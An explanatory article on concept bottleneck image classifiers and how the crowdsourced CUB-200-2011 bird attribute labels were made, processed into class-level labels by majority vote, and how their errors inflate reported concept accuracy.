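# Concept labels in image classification benchmarks: the CUB bird attributes and what their quality means for interpretable models

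## What is a concept bottleneck model, and why does it need labelled concepts?

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is an image classifier that first predicts a list of human-readable properties, called concepts, from the image, and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. In a bird classifier, the classes are species and the concepts are properties such as "has a curved beak". A person can read and change the predicted concepts, which isn't possible with an ordinary neural network that predicts species directly from pixels. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues named the design and gave it its present form in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020).

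Training a CBM requires images labelled with their true concepts, and few image collections include such labels. Researchers most often use CUB-200-2011. *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011) presents 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with a yes-or-no label on every photograph for each of 312 attributes, or about 3.7 million labels in total. Most of the attributes describe the color, pattern or shape of one part of the bird. CBM researchers treat these labels as the true concepts, so how far CUB results can justify trust in a CBM depends on how well the labels describe the birds.

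### One bird, two steps

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) traces how a trained CBM classifies a CUB photograph of a Rose-breasted Grosbeak, a songbird with a red patch on a white breast and a black-and-white tail. Park's model is a recent variant in which correcting one concept also updates the others, but it classifies images in the usual two steps.

Call the photograph x. The first part of the model, the concept predictor g, turns x into 112 probabilities, one per concept; Koh and colleagues had cut the 312 attributes down to 112, and Park follows them. For the grosbeak the concept "multi-colored breast pattern" gets a probability of 1.00, while "solid breast pattern" and "solid belly pattern" both get 0.00. A white upper tail gets 0.79 and a black bill 0.20. The second part, the label predictor f, receives these values and nothing else about the photograph. It gives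 Rose-breasted Grosbeak a probability of 83%, which is the right answer. In symbols the prediction is

ŷ = f(g(x)),

where the hat marks a predicted value. The concept layer is a bottleneck in the sense that everything f can use about the image has to pass through it.

In most CBMs for CUB, f holds one weight for each pair of species and concept. For each species, it multiplies each concept value by its weight and adds up the products, then predicts the species with the highest total. This makes it easy to calculate how much each concept contributed to the decision. Park multiplies each weight by the difference between the concept's probability in this photograph and its average over the training photographs. For the grosbeak, the strongest evidence is the absence of a solid pattern on the belly and on the breast. Wrongly marking a concept as absent can therefore distort the prediction as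 badly as wrongly marking one as present.

Training requires triplets (x, c, y), where x is a photograph, c gives a label of 0 or 1 for each of 112 concepts, and y is the bird's species. After training, the model needs only x.

Researchers then report two scores on photographs that the model has not seen. Task accuracy is the share of photographs whose species the model predicts correctly. Concept accuracy is the share of image-concept pairs whose predicted value, usually after rounding at 0.5, matches the label. Concept accuracy makes a model look somewhat better than it is, because most concepts are absent from most birds. Koh and colleagues put the imbalance at about one to nine for the average concept and gave the rarer value more weight in training, because a model could otherwise do well by always predicting "absent".

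### Independent, sequential and joint training

Training adjusts each part to reduce a loss, a number that measures its errors. T is the loss on the species, and Cⱼ is the loss on concept j. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of combining these losses.

Independent training fits the two parts separately. The concept predictor g minimizes the sum of the losses Cⱼ(gⱼ(x), cⱼ) over all concepts and training photographs. The label predictor f minimizes T(f(c), y), so it learns to predict species from the concept labels rather than from g's output. It receives g's output, including any mistakes, only at test time. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025), this scheme keeps the concepts closest to their human meaning, but f has to work with inputs unlike those it was trained on.

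Sequential training removes that mismatch by training g as before and then training f on g's predictions to minimize T(f(g(x)), y). If g often misses striped chests, f can learn to give that concept less weight.

Joint training adjusts both parts at once, with a single loss for each photograph:

T(f(g(x)), y) + λ · [C₁(g₁(x), c₁) + C₂(g₂(x), c₂) + … + C₁₁₂(g₁₁₂(x), c₁₁₂)].

The number λ sets the weight of the concepts relative to the species. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary classifier that ignores the concept labels, and as λ grows without limit, the scheme approaches sequential training. For CUB, Koh and colleagues searched for the value that gave the highest task accuracy while keeping concept accuracy high, and chose 0.01. The formula has 112 concept terms, so together they carry a weight of 1.12 against 1 for the species. In this scheme, unlike the other two, errors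 in naming the species also change g, so the concept scores can drift from the concept labels when that helps tell species apart.

### Soft scores, hard scores and embeddings

A hard CBM passes its concept predictions to f as zeros and ones, while a soft CBM passes the probabilities, so that the grosbeak's black bill enters f as 0.20 rather than as "absent". *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) describes a hard version that rounds each probability to zero or one, using 0.5 as the threshold. Park instead averages the species prediction over the possible lists of zeros and ones, weighting each list by its probability.

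Soft scores give f more information than hard ones, but they can also cause leakage, in which the exact probabilities carry information about the species that isn't part of what the concepts mean. In Park's experiments on CUB, accuracy was nearly the same, at 67.5% for the soft CBM and 67.3% for the hard one. For sequential and joint training, Koh and colleagues used a third form, the unbounded raw scores that are converted into probabilities. When they passed probabilities to f instead, the joint model's task error rose from 0.199 to 0.224. They suspected that restricting the scores to between 0 and 1 had made training harder.

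In an intervention, a person replaces the value of a predicted concept, and f computes the class again. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a CBM misses a bird's striped chest and names the wrong species. When the user switches that concept on, the prediction becomes correct.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also proposed a widely used extension, the concept embedding model (CEM). For every concept a CEM computes two vectors from the image, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mixes them according to the predicted probability p:

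p · (present vector) + (1 − p) · (absent vector).

The label predictor f receives the mixed vectors. To intervene, a person sets p to 1 or 0, so that f receives one of the two vectors unmixed. On CUB each vector has 16 entries, so f receives 1,792 numbers instead of the 112 it would receive in a CBM. This larger input makes CEMs more accurate. Park reports 69.6% task accuracy for a CEM on CUB against 67.5% for the soft CBM, and Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, report 76.9% against 72.6% for a jointly trained CBM. But the vectors depend on the whole image, and nothing in the design limits each one to information about its named concept.

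### An old idea, and what Koh and colleagues found

Researchers were classifying things by nameable attributes before the term "concept bottleneck" existed. In *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009) trained 65 classifiers for traits such as "mustache" or "wearing hat" to help determine whether two photographs show the same person. They ran the classifiers on both faces, and a final classifier compared the two lists of outputs. This cut the error rate on the main benchmark of the time by about 24% relative to the best earlier method. The training labels came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. Three workers judged each image, and the team kept a label only where all three agreed.

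In the same year, Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, used attributes to recognize animals without training images of them. They described 50 kinds of animal with 85 attributes, learned to detect the attributes from photographs of some of the animals, and identified the others from their descriptions. An attribute layer makes this possible because "striped" means the same thing on a new animal as on a familiar one.

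Neural networks that learn directly from pixels to classes soon overtook such systems, and researchers came to believe that a model had to be less accurate if it predicted classes from named concepts. Koh and colleagues tested that belief with modern networks. Their method resizes one layer of an existing network to have one unit per concept, and adds a loss that trains each unit to match one concept. For CUB they started from Inception-v3, a standard image network, and used a single linear layer as f. The table gives their test errors, so a task error of 0.199 means a task accuracy of 80.1%.

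| Model | Task error on CUB | Concept error on CUB |
|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 0.240 | 0.034 |
| Sequential CBM | 0.243 | 0.034 |
| Joint CBM | 0.199 | 0.031 |
| Standard network | 0.175 | 0.093 (concepts recovered afterwards) |

The joint CBM came within two and a half percentage points of the standard network, while the other two trailed it by more than six. On the study's second task, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, the CBMs did as well as the standard network or slightly better. Koh and colleagues concluded that CBMs can compete on accuracy, and this result is a large part of why the design later became popular.

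The joint CBM has the lowest concept error of the three models, even though it can adjust its concept scores toward whatever separates the species. We therefore can't tell from a low average concept error alone why the joint model is better at naming species, though leakage is one possible explanation.

The last row of the table helps explain why a CBM needs concept labels. A network trained only on species learned concepts such as wing color less well than networks trained on concept labels. Koh and colleagues fitted a simple linear classifier for each concept to the internal activations of this standard network, and the concept error was about three times that of the CBMs. The F1 score, which ignores the easy cases where the model correctly predicts that a concept is absent, was 0.77 for the standard network and 0.92 for the CBMs.

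In the same study, Koh and colleagues also trained a network that predicts the concepts alongside the species. Its task error was 0.162, lower than that of any model in the table, so concept labels can evidently improve a classifier without a bottleneck. But this network does not use its predicted concepts to predict the species, so changing a concept does not change the species prediction. The reason to accept a CBM's lower accuracy therefore has to be what people can do with its concepts.

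### Two promises that depend on the labels

Saralajew and colleagues name two promises: a person can inspect a decision through the concepts that produced it (interpretability) and correct the decision by correcting the concepts (intervenability). Someone can compare the grosbeak's scores with the photograph to check whether the breast really is multi-colored. They can also ask which changes to the concepts would have changed the prediction. In an illustration from Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, a model classifies a medium-sized black bird with a black beak as a crow, and changing the size to "large" changes the prediction to raven. Correction is most useful when the concepts are easier for a person to judge than the class. For example, far more people can identify the color of a sparrow's wing than its species.

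Neither benefit is guaranteed. Bogani and colleagues tested CBMs with 705 participants, some of whom had to tell two sparrow species apart using six CUB concepts. The models improved people's decisions only under certain conditions, one of which was that the concepts were easy to identify.

More basically, the concept labels have to be true of the image. If a branch hides the bird's chest in a photograph but the label for "striped chest" is "present", the concept loss penalizes g for a low score even though no stripes are visible. To reduce this loss, g has to use something else that tends to go with striped chests in the training set, perhaps the shape of the head. If the test labels contain the same kind of error, concept accuracy will count the resulting prediction as correct.

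A person who inspects such a model reads "striped chest" as a statement about the chest, when the score depends on the head. Correction fails for a related reason, which Saralajew and colleagues explain using the concept "curved beak". In sequential and joint training, f learns how to use concept scores from the scores that g produces. If the score for "curved beak" depends on cues to the species elsewhere in the image, f learns to treat it as evidence of the species. A user who looks at the beak and changes the score then gives f a value with a different meaning from those in training. Independent training does not avoid the problem, because f then learns directly from the labels, including any errors.

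Koh and colleagues wrote that the validity of interventions depends on how well the predicted concepts align with the true ones, and they proposed estimating this alignment by measuring concept accuracy on held-out images. They cautioned against expecting meaningful results from interventions where concept accuracy is low. For example, in their X-ray experiments, a joint model with too small a λ learned poorly aligned concepts, and supplying the true values made its predictions slightly worse.

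The argument is sound as long as the labels are the true concepts. Koh and colleagues use one symbol, c, for both, so their formulas don't distinguish between them. The difference matters a great deal on CUB, because concept accuracy measures agreement with the labels, and a model can agree closely with a label that is wrong about the photograph. They acknowledged part of this problem, noting that a model that has learned spurious correlations can still reach high concept accuracy if the held-out images share them. They also called their CUB intervention results optimistic, because the simulated expert never made a mistake and they assumed that all birds of a species had the same concept values. Each attribute label in CUB came from a single crowdworker who was not an expert on birds, whereas Kumar and colleagues had required three workers to agree on a label.

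## How were the CUB attribute labels made, and how reliable are they?

Wah and colleagues built CUB as a hard test for computer vision, in which a program must tell apart categories that look alike, such as species of sparrow. In their report on the dataset, they offered the attributes for research on recognizing properties that many species share. They also hoped other researchers would study how reliable such labels are, and warned that attribute labels contain more errors and more personal judgment than species labels.

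### From Flickr to 312 attributes

Wah and colleagues took the species names from an online field guide and searched for each name on Flickr. Several Mechanical Turk workers then looked at each photograph, and the team used their answers to filter the collection. Most species ended up with 60 photographs. They show birds perching, swimming and flying, some partly covered by branches.

Workers drew a box around each bird. For each of 15 body parts, such as the beak, belly and tail, they either clicked on its position or reported that the photograph did not show it. Five workers marked the parts in each photograph, and the dataset gives the median of their clicks as the part's true position.

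The attributes come from whatbird.com, a website that helps people identify birds from their appearance. They fall into 28 groups, such as belly color. Each group has a list of options (belly color has 15), and each option counts as one of the 312 attributes. Published counts differ slightly. The README file that Wah and colleagues supply with the dataset gives the number of attributes as both 322 and 312, and other papers count 311 attributes or 29 groups.

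The list comes from a site for identifying birds, so it includes words that many people seldom use, such as the colors "rufous" (reddish brown) and "buff" (pale yellowish brown).

### One question on the annotator's screen

*The Ignorant Led by the Blind* (Branson, Van Horn and colleagues, 2014) shows a typical question. A person looks at a photograph and is asked for the color of the wing. They tick both black and white, then rate the answer as "definitely" rather than "probably" or "guessing". Wing color allows several answers, while a question such as the bird's overall shape allows only one. Workers who labelled CUB could also choose "not visible" if the photograph did not show the part (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011, *Multiclass Recognition and Part Localization with Humans in the Loop*).

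That one answer about the wing produces 15 labels. Black and white are labeled "present", and the other 13 colors are labeled "absent". The worker didn't have to judge each color separately, so "absent" only means that the worker didn't tick that color. All 312 labels for a photograph come from 28 such answers.

The certainty score also applies to the whole answer rather than to each option. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins, Raman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a worker who is sure that a beak is not rounded but can't decide between "dagger-like" and "pointed". A rating of "probably" doesn't show which options caused the doubt. The amount of doubt is also unclear, because one person might use "probably" for 60% confidence and another for 90%.

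Each line of the published file lists the photograph number, the attribute number, a 0 or 1 for absent or present, the certainty score and the time taken. The present-or-absent column has no third value for parts that can't be seen, so when a worker chose "not visible" for the tail, the file still has a 0 or 1 for every tail attribute. A researcher who ignores the certainty column will treat these values as facts about the tail.

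People answered attribute questions quickly, taking 7.64 seconds on average in experiments by Wah and colleagues, though clicking on a part took only 3.01 seconds. At 7.64 seconds each, 28 questions take about three and a half minutes per photograph, or roughly 700 hours for the whole dataset. Collecting five answers to every question would have taken about 3,500 hours.

### How many people answered for each photograph?

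The publications about CUB seem to disagree on how many workers labelled the attributes of each image. The dataset report announces annotations from multiple workers per training image and does not limit this to the part locations. The README describes each line of attribute labels as one combination of image, attribute and worker, which also suggests that several workers labelled the same image. Branson and colleagues show example photographs with five answers to each attribute question.

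In the conference paper on *Multiclass Recognition*, Wah and colleagues write that one worker answered the attribute questions for each image, while five workers located the parts. The examples with five answers almost certainly come from an earlier dataset, because they cover 25 attribute groups instead of 28. Welinder, Branson and colleagues released that dataset, *Caltech-UCSD Birds 200*, in 2010, with the same number of species and about half as many photographs. It had 25 groups and three to five answers per question, according to *Visipedia Tool Ecosystem for Dataset Curation and Annotation*, a set of slides by Belongie, one of the dataset's creators.

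| | CUB-200 (2010) | CUB-200-2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 6,033 | 11,788 |
| Attribute groups | 25 | 28 |
| Yes-or-no attributes | 288 | 312 |
| Workers answering each attribute question | 3 to 5 | 1 |
| Part locations | none | 15 parts, 5 workers each |

The 2011 dataset has more photographs and more attributes, but it lacks the repeated answers that would help most in checking the labels. If four workers call a belly white and one calls it yellow, the yellow answer stands out. With only one answer per photograph, a researcher can compare it only with answers about other birds of the same species.

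The files also don't identify the workers, as Collins and colleagues note, so nobody can find the careless ones and discount their answers. If one person answered all 28 questions about a photograph, as the wording of the conference paper suggests, mistakes are probably concentrated in some photographs rather than spread evenly.

The workers were ordinary Mechanical Turk users, though a few knew about birds. In comments Belongie collected, one worker said they enjoyed the tasks as a bird watcher, and another said they had never really studied birds.

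### Why noisy answers suited the original purpose

The team behind CUB was building a program to identify birds with help from people who can't identify birds themselves. Branson, Wah and colleagues (2010), in *Visual Recognition with Humans in the Loop*, compared it to the game of twenty questions. The program analyzes a photograph, and the user then answers questions about visible properties, such as whether the belly is white. The program selects each question to narrow down the species as much as possible, and combines the answers with its image analysis.

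Lecture slides by Hays, *Data Sets and Crowdsourcing*, report that on the 2010 dataset, answers from users raised accuracy from 19% with computer vision alone to 66%. With computer vision, users had to answer an average of 6.43 questions before the program found the right species, down from 11.11 without it.

Such a program has to expect wrong answers. If it eliminated every species that didn't match an answer, one mistake could eliminate the right one. The designers therefore estimated how often people say yes to each question for each species. In the version that Branson and colleagues published in 2014, the estimate is

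p(yes | species) = (β · q + k) / (β + n).

Here n is the number of training photographs of the species, k is the number of those photographs for which the worker answered yes, and q is the share of yes answers across all species. The constant β, set to 4, pulls the estimate toward q, most strongly when a species has few photographs.

If workers saw a white belly in 24 of 30 photographs of a species, and in 30% of all photographs, the estimate for that species is (4 × 0.30 + 24) / (4 + 30), or about 0.74. If a user says that the belly is not white, the program multiplies the species' score by 0.26. This makes the species less likely but doesn't rule it out, and later answers can make it more likely again.

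For this purpose, the program needs a record of what untrained people report when they look at a bird, including their mistakes. The designers tested the program by drawing stored answers from the dataset in place of a live user's. One answer per photograph was enough, because the estimate pools the answers from all photographs of a species.

They write *a* for the true value of an attribute and *ã* for a person's perception of it. They mention field guides as a possible source for *a*, since one can learn from them that the crown of a blue jay is blue. The image-level labels in CUB are values of *ã*, so a CBM trained on them learns to predict what a worker would tick. Koh and colleagues recognized that the labels were noisy and replaced them with the majority answer for each species.

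### What goes wrong in the labels

Several attributes have near-synonyms. One worker may call a reddish belly "red" while another calls a belly of the same color "rufous". Each color is a separate attribute, so the two photographs get opposite labels for both "red" and "rufous", even though neither worker was careless. Collins and colleagues suggest that people may be unwilling to select several related colors, such as orange and red, when they also have to say how likely each one is.

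Vague or unfamiliar terms cause errors that many people share. When Collins and colleagues had people relabel some CUB photographs, the annotators rarely chose "buff", even where it was appropriate. The options for overall shape include "gull-like" and "duck-like", which are only useful to someone who can picture those birds and judge how close the resemblance has to be. Asking more people doesn't solve this problem, because if most of them avoid "buff", the majority will still be wrong about buff-colored birds.

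The part in question may also be out of view in the photograph, for example the back of a bird that faces the camera or a wing behind a branch. The right answer is then "not visible", but some people describe the part anyway. Collins and colleagues show an example in which the wing is obscured and the annotator's stated confidence about its shape is badly off. Such an answer may be true of the species, but it is a poor training label because the image doesn't show the part, as with the "striped chest" label on a bird whose chest is hidden.

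Bad photographs lead workers to guess. In the examples with five answers per question, workers often chose "guessing" for a poor picture of a whip-poor-will, a well-camouflaged brown bird. Workers can also be unsure about only one part of a bird. For an ivory gull, they were sure about the color of the crown and the eyes but very unsure about the legs. These ratings help to find doubtful labels, although workers can guess correctly or be wrong when they choose "definitely".

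Finally, people make mistakes. Branson and colleagues found that workers asked to click on a part occasionally clicked on a completely different one. A worker who similarly confuses the belly with the breast will enter the wrong color or pattern without doubting the answer. These mistakes are the easiest to correct by collecting repeated answers, since several people are unlikely to make the same mistake on the same photograph.

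Two birds of the same species can have different labels that are both correct, because in many species males and females have different colors, as do young and adult birds. *Building a bird recognition app and large scale dataset with citizen scientists* (Van Horn, Branson and colleagues, 2015) introduced NABirds, a dataset built with ornithologists from Cornell University, who divided species into visual categories by sex, age or plumage. CUB has no such categories. If a third of the photographs of a species are labeled "brown back", we can't tell from the labels alone whether the workers disagreed about the color or a third of the birds were female.

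### Wrong species names are a separate problem

Van Horn and colleagues measured errors in CUB's species names but not in its attribute labels. A photograph can have one kind of error without the other. Experts from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology went through the entire dataset and found 494 photographs labeled with the wrong species. Of these, 242 showed another of the dataset's 200 species, and 252 showed a bird outside those 200. The paper puts the error rate at about 4.4%, though 494 out of 11,788 photographs is closer to 4.2%.

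These errors entered when the team collected the photographs. Flickr users had given some birds the wrong name, and the workers who filtered the pictures did not notice, because untrained workers identify birds poorly. In a test with up to 37 similar species to choose from, Van Horn and colleagues combined the answers of ten Mechanical Turk workers for each photograph, and the combined answers were still wrong more than 30% of the time. The names in CUB are mostly right because Flickr users know their birds fairly well. About 84% of the pictures returned by a search for a species showed that species.

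The same study found that Mechanical Turk workers located bird parts as accurately as bird enthusiasts did. Attribute questions probably fall between these two tasks in difficulty. Anyone can see that a wing is dark, but choosing among 15 colors or 14 body shapes takes some familiarity with the terms.

Errors in the species names do limited damage in training. Van Horn and colleagues trained image classifiers on deliberately corrupted labels and found that test error rose by much less than the share of wrong labels. They still considered an expert-checked test set necessary for measuring accuracy properly. An error rate of about 4% is small next to the 20% of test photographs that Koh and colleagues' joint CBM misclassified. In a small experiment by Branson and colleagues, even expert birders identified only about 93% of the CUB photographs, because they normally also rely on sound, behavior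 and location.

A wrong species name doesn't affect a photograph's image-level attribute labels, because the worker described the bird in the photograph. But when researchers give every photograph the attributes of its named species, a misnamed bird gets another species' attributes.

Species accuracy on CUB also has a weakness unrelated to the labels, because a network may already have been trained on some of the test photographs. Caltech (2011) warns on the dataset's web page that some CUB photographs also appear in ImageNet, a large image collection on which researchers commonly train a network before adapting it to a new task.

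### How well do annotators know when they are unsure?

The certainty scores in CUB would be a good basis for cleaning the labels if people were right whenever they felt sure. To test how far confidence can be trusted, Collins and colleagues collected new labels, released as CUB-S. They recruited 89 people through Prolific, an online service for finding study participants, and paid them $9 an hour plus a bonus. Each person answered all 28 attribute questions for two photographs from the CUB test set, for a total of 4,984 answers.

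These answers are much more detailed than the original ones. For each question, participants selected every option they found plausible and dragged a bar to show how probable each one was. Someone looking at a half-hidden tail could give 60% to one shape and 40% to another, whereas a CUB worker could only tick a shape and add "probably".

The measure of success was calibration. A person is well calibrated if, among all the options to which they give a probability of 70%, about 70% are in fact present. Collins and colleagues used a standard measure, the expected calibration error. It sorts the answers into bins by stated probability and compares the average probability in each bin with the share of options that were correct:

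ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |correct_b − stated_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the number of all answers. A perfectly calibrated person scores 0.

Most participants scored well, and a few scored very badly. But Collins and colleagues point out that the good scores are largely due to easy cases. Hardly any birds are purple, so leaving purple at 0% is nearly always right, and most of the 312 options are just as easy to rule out for any given bird. Imagine a participant who correctly gives 0% to 282 options and gives 100% to the other 30, of which only 15 are present. The calibration error is (30/312) × 0.5, or about 0.05, which looks excellent even though half of the participant's 100% ratings are wrong.

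Participants' ratings also tended to be too extreme. Options rated improbable were present more often than the ratings implied, and options rated highly probable were present less often. The two most common values were 0 and 100. Collins and colleagues think participants saved effort by leaving some plausible options at zero and rounding "very likely" up to "certain". They could not tell whether their interface encouraged this or whether it happens whenever crowdworkers state probabilities. If the original CUB workers took similar shortcuts, some of their "definitely" ratings mean only that an answer seemed likely.

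These results are seriously limited because Collins and colleagues had no expert labels for the photographs to use as correct answers. Instead, they averaged the original CUB labels over all birds of a species, an approximation they describe as much less noisy than the CUB-S labels but not definitive. Averaging removes mistakes that only one worker made but keeps those that most workers share, so a participant who correctly recognizes a buff-colored belly may count as wrong because the original workers avoided the word "buff". The average also ignores differences between individual birds, so an accurate description of a brown female can count as an error in a species whose photographs mostly show black males. The calibration scores therefore partly measure agreement with the earlier workers. But some disagreements were genuine mistakes, which Collins and colleagues found when they checked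 the new labels by hand.

The results can't provide an error rate for CUB as a whole either, because CUB-S covers at most 178 of the 11,788 photographs and Collins and colleagues deliberately included difficult ones. About half of the CUB-S photographs were ones that both CBMs and CEMs had misclassified in each of four training runs. The study does show that people differ widely in how well they judge their own certainty. Researchers can measure this for each participant in CUB-S and adjust for it, but they can't do so with the original CUB labels, because the files don't show which worker gave which answer.

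## What changes when every bird of a species is given the same labels?

Most CBM research on CUB uses a version of the workers' answers processed by Koh and colleagues, in which all photographs of a species have the same 112 labels. These class-level labels are less noisy than the image-level labels, but they mean something different. The image-level label "black belly: present" means that a worker reported a black belly in that photograph, while the class-level label means that workers reported one in most photographs of the species. A photograph can therefore have the class-level label even if the bird's belly is white or isn't visible.

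### How 312 attributes became 112

Koh and colleagues gave all photographs of a species the same labels by majority vote. If workers had marked an attribute "present" in more than 50% of a species' photographs, they labeled it "present" in all of them, and otherwise "absent". They then kept the 112 attributes that were present in at least 10 of the 200 species after the vote.

Koh and colleagues used the vote to reduce the noise from single answers and near-synonyms. They dropped the rare attributes as too sparse, just as they had removed any finding absent from at least 95% of the training images in their knee X-ray data. Those findings gave the model too few examples to learn from, and including them made its arthritis grades less accurate. Ten species out of 200 is 5%, so the two cutoffs are about equally strict. Unlike the bird images, the X-rays kept their individual labels, with no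 vote.

Giving all birds of a species the same labels is an approximation that Koh and colleagues describe as mostly true for CUB. The exceptions they name are parts hidden from view, differences between the sexes, and differences between young and adult birds.

Their paper doesn't discuss ties, though "more than 50%" implies that a tie gives "absent". It also doesn't say whether a hidden part counts as a "no", which can change the result. Suppose the tail is out of view in 20 of a species' 60 photographs, and workers ticked "black" in 25 of the other 40. Black tails are then marked "absent" if all 60 photographs count (42%), but "present" if only the 40 that show a tail count (63%). Researchers who use the processed files inherit whichever rule Koh and colleagues applied. For example, the CUB loader in PyTorch Concepts, a software library for concept-based models, downloads labels that have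 already been through the vote (*Source code for torch_concepts.data.datasets.cub*).

The loader also lists the 112 remaining attributes. All 28 groups keep at least one, although eye color keeps only "black" and tail shape only "notched". Colors make up 82 of the 112, of which 80 are brown, gray, yellow, black, white or buff, and the other two are a blue forehead and a blue crown. No red, rufous, orange, olive or green attribute remains for any body part. A CBM trained on these labels therefore has no concept for the red patch on a Rose-breasted Grosbeak's breast or the red of a cardinal. The list also lacks "curved beak" and both "red belly" and "rufous belly", the pair that Koh and colleagues used to illustrate the noise.

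### One species before and after the vote

Suppose a species has 60 photographs, 36 of black-bellied males and 24 of white-bellied females. If every belly is visible and the workers make no mistakes, black wins the vote 60% to 40%.

| Photographs | Attribute | Image-level label | Class-level label | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 males | black belly | present | present | yes |
| 36 males | white belly | absent | absent | yes |
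| 24 females | black belly | absent | present | no |
| 24 females | white belly | present | absent | no |

The two sets of labels agree on 72 of 120 image-concept pairs, or 60%. All of the errors are in the labels for females, which are now labeled as having a male's belly.

If workers marked an attribute in k of a species' n photographs, and all n count in the vote, the agreement for that attribute is the larger of k/n and 1 − k/n, so it can't fall below 50%, however inconsistent the workers were. Attributes that nobody marked raise the average further. For this species, four of the six belly colors among the 112 concepts are absent from every photograph both before and after the vote. Agreement over all six is 312 out of 360, or 87%, even though the vote gives every female the wrong belly color.

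### How often the two sets of labels disagree

Saralajew and colleagues compared the class-level labels for the 112 concepts with the workers' original answers. The two sets agree on about 82% of image-concept pairs, below the 87% for belly color in the invented species. On average, about 20 of a photograph's 112 class-level labels contradict the worker's answers.

Saralajew and colleagues then repeated the comparison using only answers that workers had rated "definitely", about 55% of the total. Agreement rose to just 84%, which implies about 80% agreement among the excluded answers. Doubtful answers are therefore only slightly worse than confident ones by this measure.

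In 64–65% of the conflicts, the worker marked the concept as present but the class-level label is "absent". In the rest, the class-level label is "present" but the worker didn't mark the concept.

These figures look different once we consider how few labels are "present" at all. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, report that 80% of the concept values in their processed CUB data are 0. Combining that share with the agreement rate and the direction of the conflicts gives a rough breakdown of all image-concept pairs:

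| | Worker marked it present | Worker marked it absent |
|---|---|---|
| Class-level label "present" (20%) | 14% | 6% |
| Class-level label "absent" (80%) | 12% | 68% |

Workers agreed with the class-level label about 85% of the time when it was "absent" but only about two-thirds of the time when it was "present". The overall 82% agreement therefore overstates the reliability of the labels that matter most to someone reading an explanation, which are those that mark a visible property as present.

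### Are hidden parts the main cause?

Saralajew and colleagues name three causes of disagreement: parts that the photograph doesn't show, real differences between birds that the vote removes, and mistakes by workers. They consider visibility a main cause because agreement is lowest for attributes that workers often couldn't see, such as details of the tail, and higher for overall color and size.

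The direction of the conflicts doesn't fit this explanation well. Only 35–36% of them pair a class-level label of "present" with a worker's label of "absent", which is what we would expect if, for example, a branch hid a black belly. Some of the other conflicts may also involve hidden parts, because workers sometimes described what they couldn't see. But agreement rises by only two percentage points among the "definitely" answers, which exclude everything that workers marked as not visible. It should rise sharply if hidden parts caused most of the disagreement. Tail and wing shapes also have vaguer names than colors do, so a worker who sees a wing clearly may still hesitate between "rounded" and "broad".

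Differences between the sexes don't account for the imbalance either. In the invented species, the females produce 24 conflicts in each direction.

A split vote, however, produces only one kind of conflict, in which a worker saw a concept and the vote removed it. Suppose all 60 birds of a species have the same reddish-brown belly, and 25 workers call it brown, 20 rufous and 15 red. No color gets more than 30 votes, so the class-level labels give the species no belly color, and all 60 ticks become conflicts. Near-synonyms were one of the reasons for voting, and they are probably also a reason why so many conflicts are of this kind. "Rufous" and "red" did not make the final list of 112, but "brown" and "buff" did, and workers can split between those two as well.

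Hidden parts could add to these conflicts indirectly if the vote counted them as "no". In the earlier example, workers saw 25 black tails, and all 25 would become conflicts because the 20 hidden tails had changed the result of the vote.

### What a model scores by always answering "absent"

If 80% of class-level labels are "absent", a model that answers "absent" for every concept in every photograph has a concept accuracy of 80% without having learned anything about birds. The error rates of 3.1% to 3.4% that Koh and colleagues report for their CBMs should therefore be compared with this model's 20% error rate, rather than the 50% expected from random guessing.

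The imbalance of about 1:9 that Koh and colleagues give for the average concept seems to contradict this, because it suggests that a constant "absent" would score 90%. They probably calculated the ratio of absent to present labels for each attribute and then averaged the ratios. The loader in PyTorch Concepts, which its developers adapted from Koh and colleagues' code, calculates a separate ratio for each attribute. The mean of such ratios depends heavily on the rarest attributes. Suppose half of the attributes are present in 34% of photographs and the other half in 6%, so that 20% of all labels are "present". The ratios are 1.9 for the common attributes and 15.7 for the rare ones, and their mean is 8.8, close to the reported 9.

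The F1 scores from the same study, which ignore correct "absent" answers, make it possible to check which figure is right. If a model misses a present concept about as often as it reports an absent one, then

F1 ≈ 1 − e / (2p),

where e is the concept error and p is the share of labels that are "present". For the CBMs, e is between 0.031 and 0.034. With p = 0.2 the formula gives an F1 of about 0.92, and with p = 0.1 it gives about 0.84. The published value is 0.92. For the concepts recovered from a standard network, e is 0.093, so the formula gives 0.77 with p = 0.2 and 0.54 with p = 0.1. The published value is 0.77. Both results support a share of 20%.

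Always answering "absent" does a little worse on the image-level labels. Workers marked about 25% of the image-concept pairs as present, according to the rough breakdown above, so this answer would score about 75%.

### Recognizing the species is enough

The joint CBM's concept accuracy of 96.9% is far above 80%, so the model has learned something, but it may not have learned to recognize the concepts in the image. With class-level labels, the concept values depend only on the species. A model could identify the species from any cue, such as the shape of the bird's head, and then output that species' list of 112 values. Saralajew and colleagues point out that a model that always gets the species right can reach 100% concept accuracy this way, without checking any of the concepts in the image.

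The lookup works well even when the model sometimes gets the species wrong, because the lists of different species overlap. Let a be the share of photographs in which the model recognizes the species, and d the average share of labels that differ between the right list and the wrong one when it doesn't. Then

concept accuracy = 1 − (1 − a) · d.

The joint CBM classifies 80.1% of photographs correctly by species. A lookup with the same success rate would match the CBM's concept accuracy of 96.9% if d were about 0.16, meaning that the wrong list differs from the right one in about 17 of 112 labels. That is plausible, since a model is more likely to confuse two sparrows than a sparrow and a pelican.

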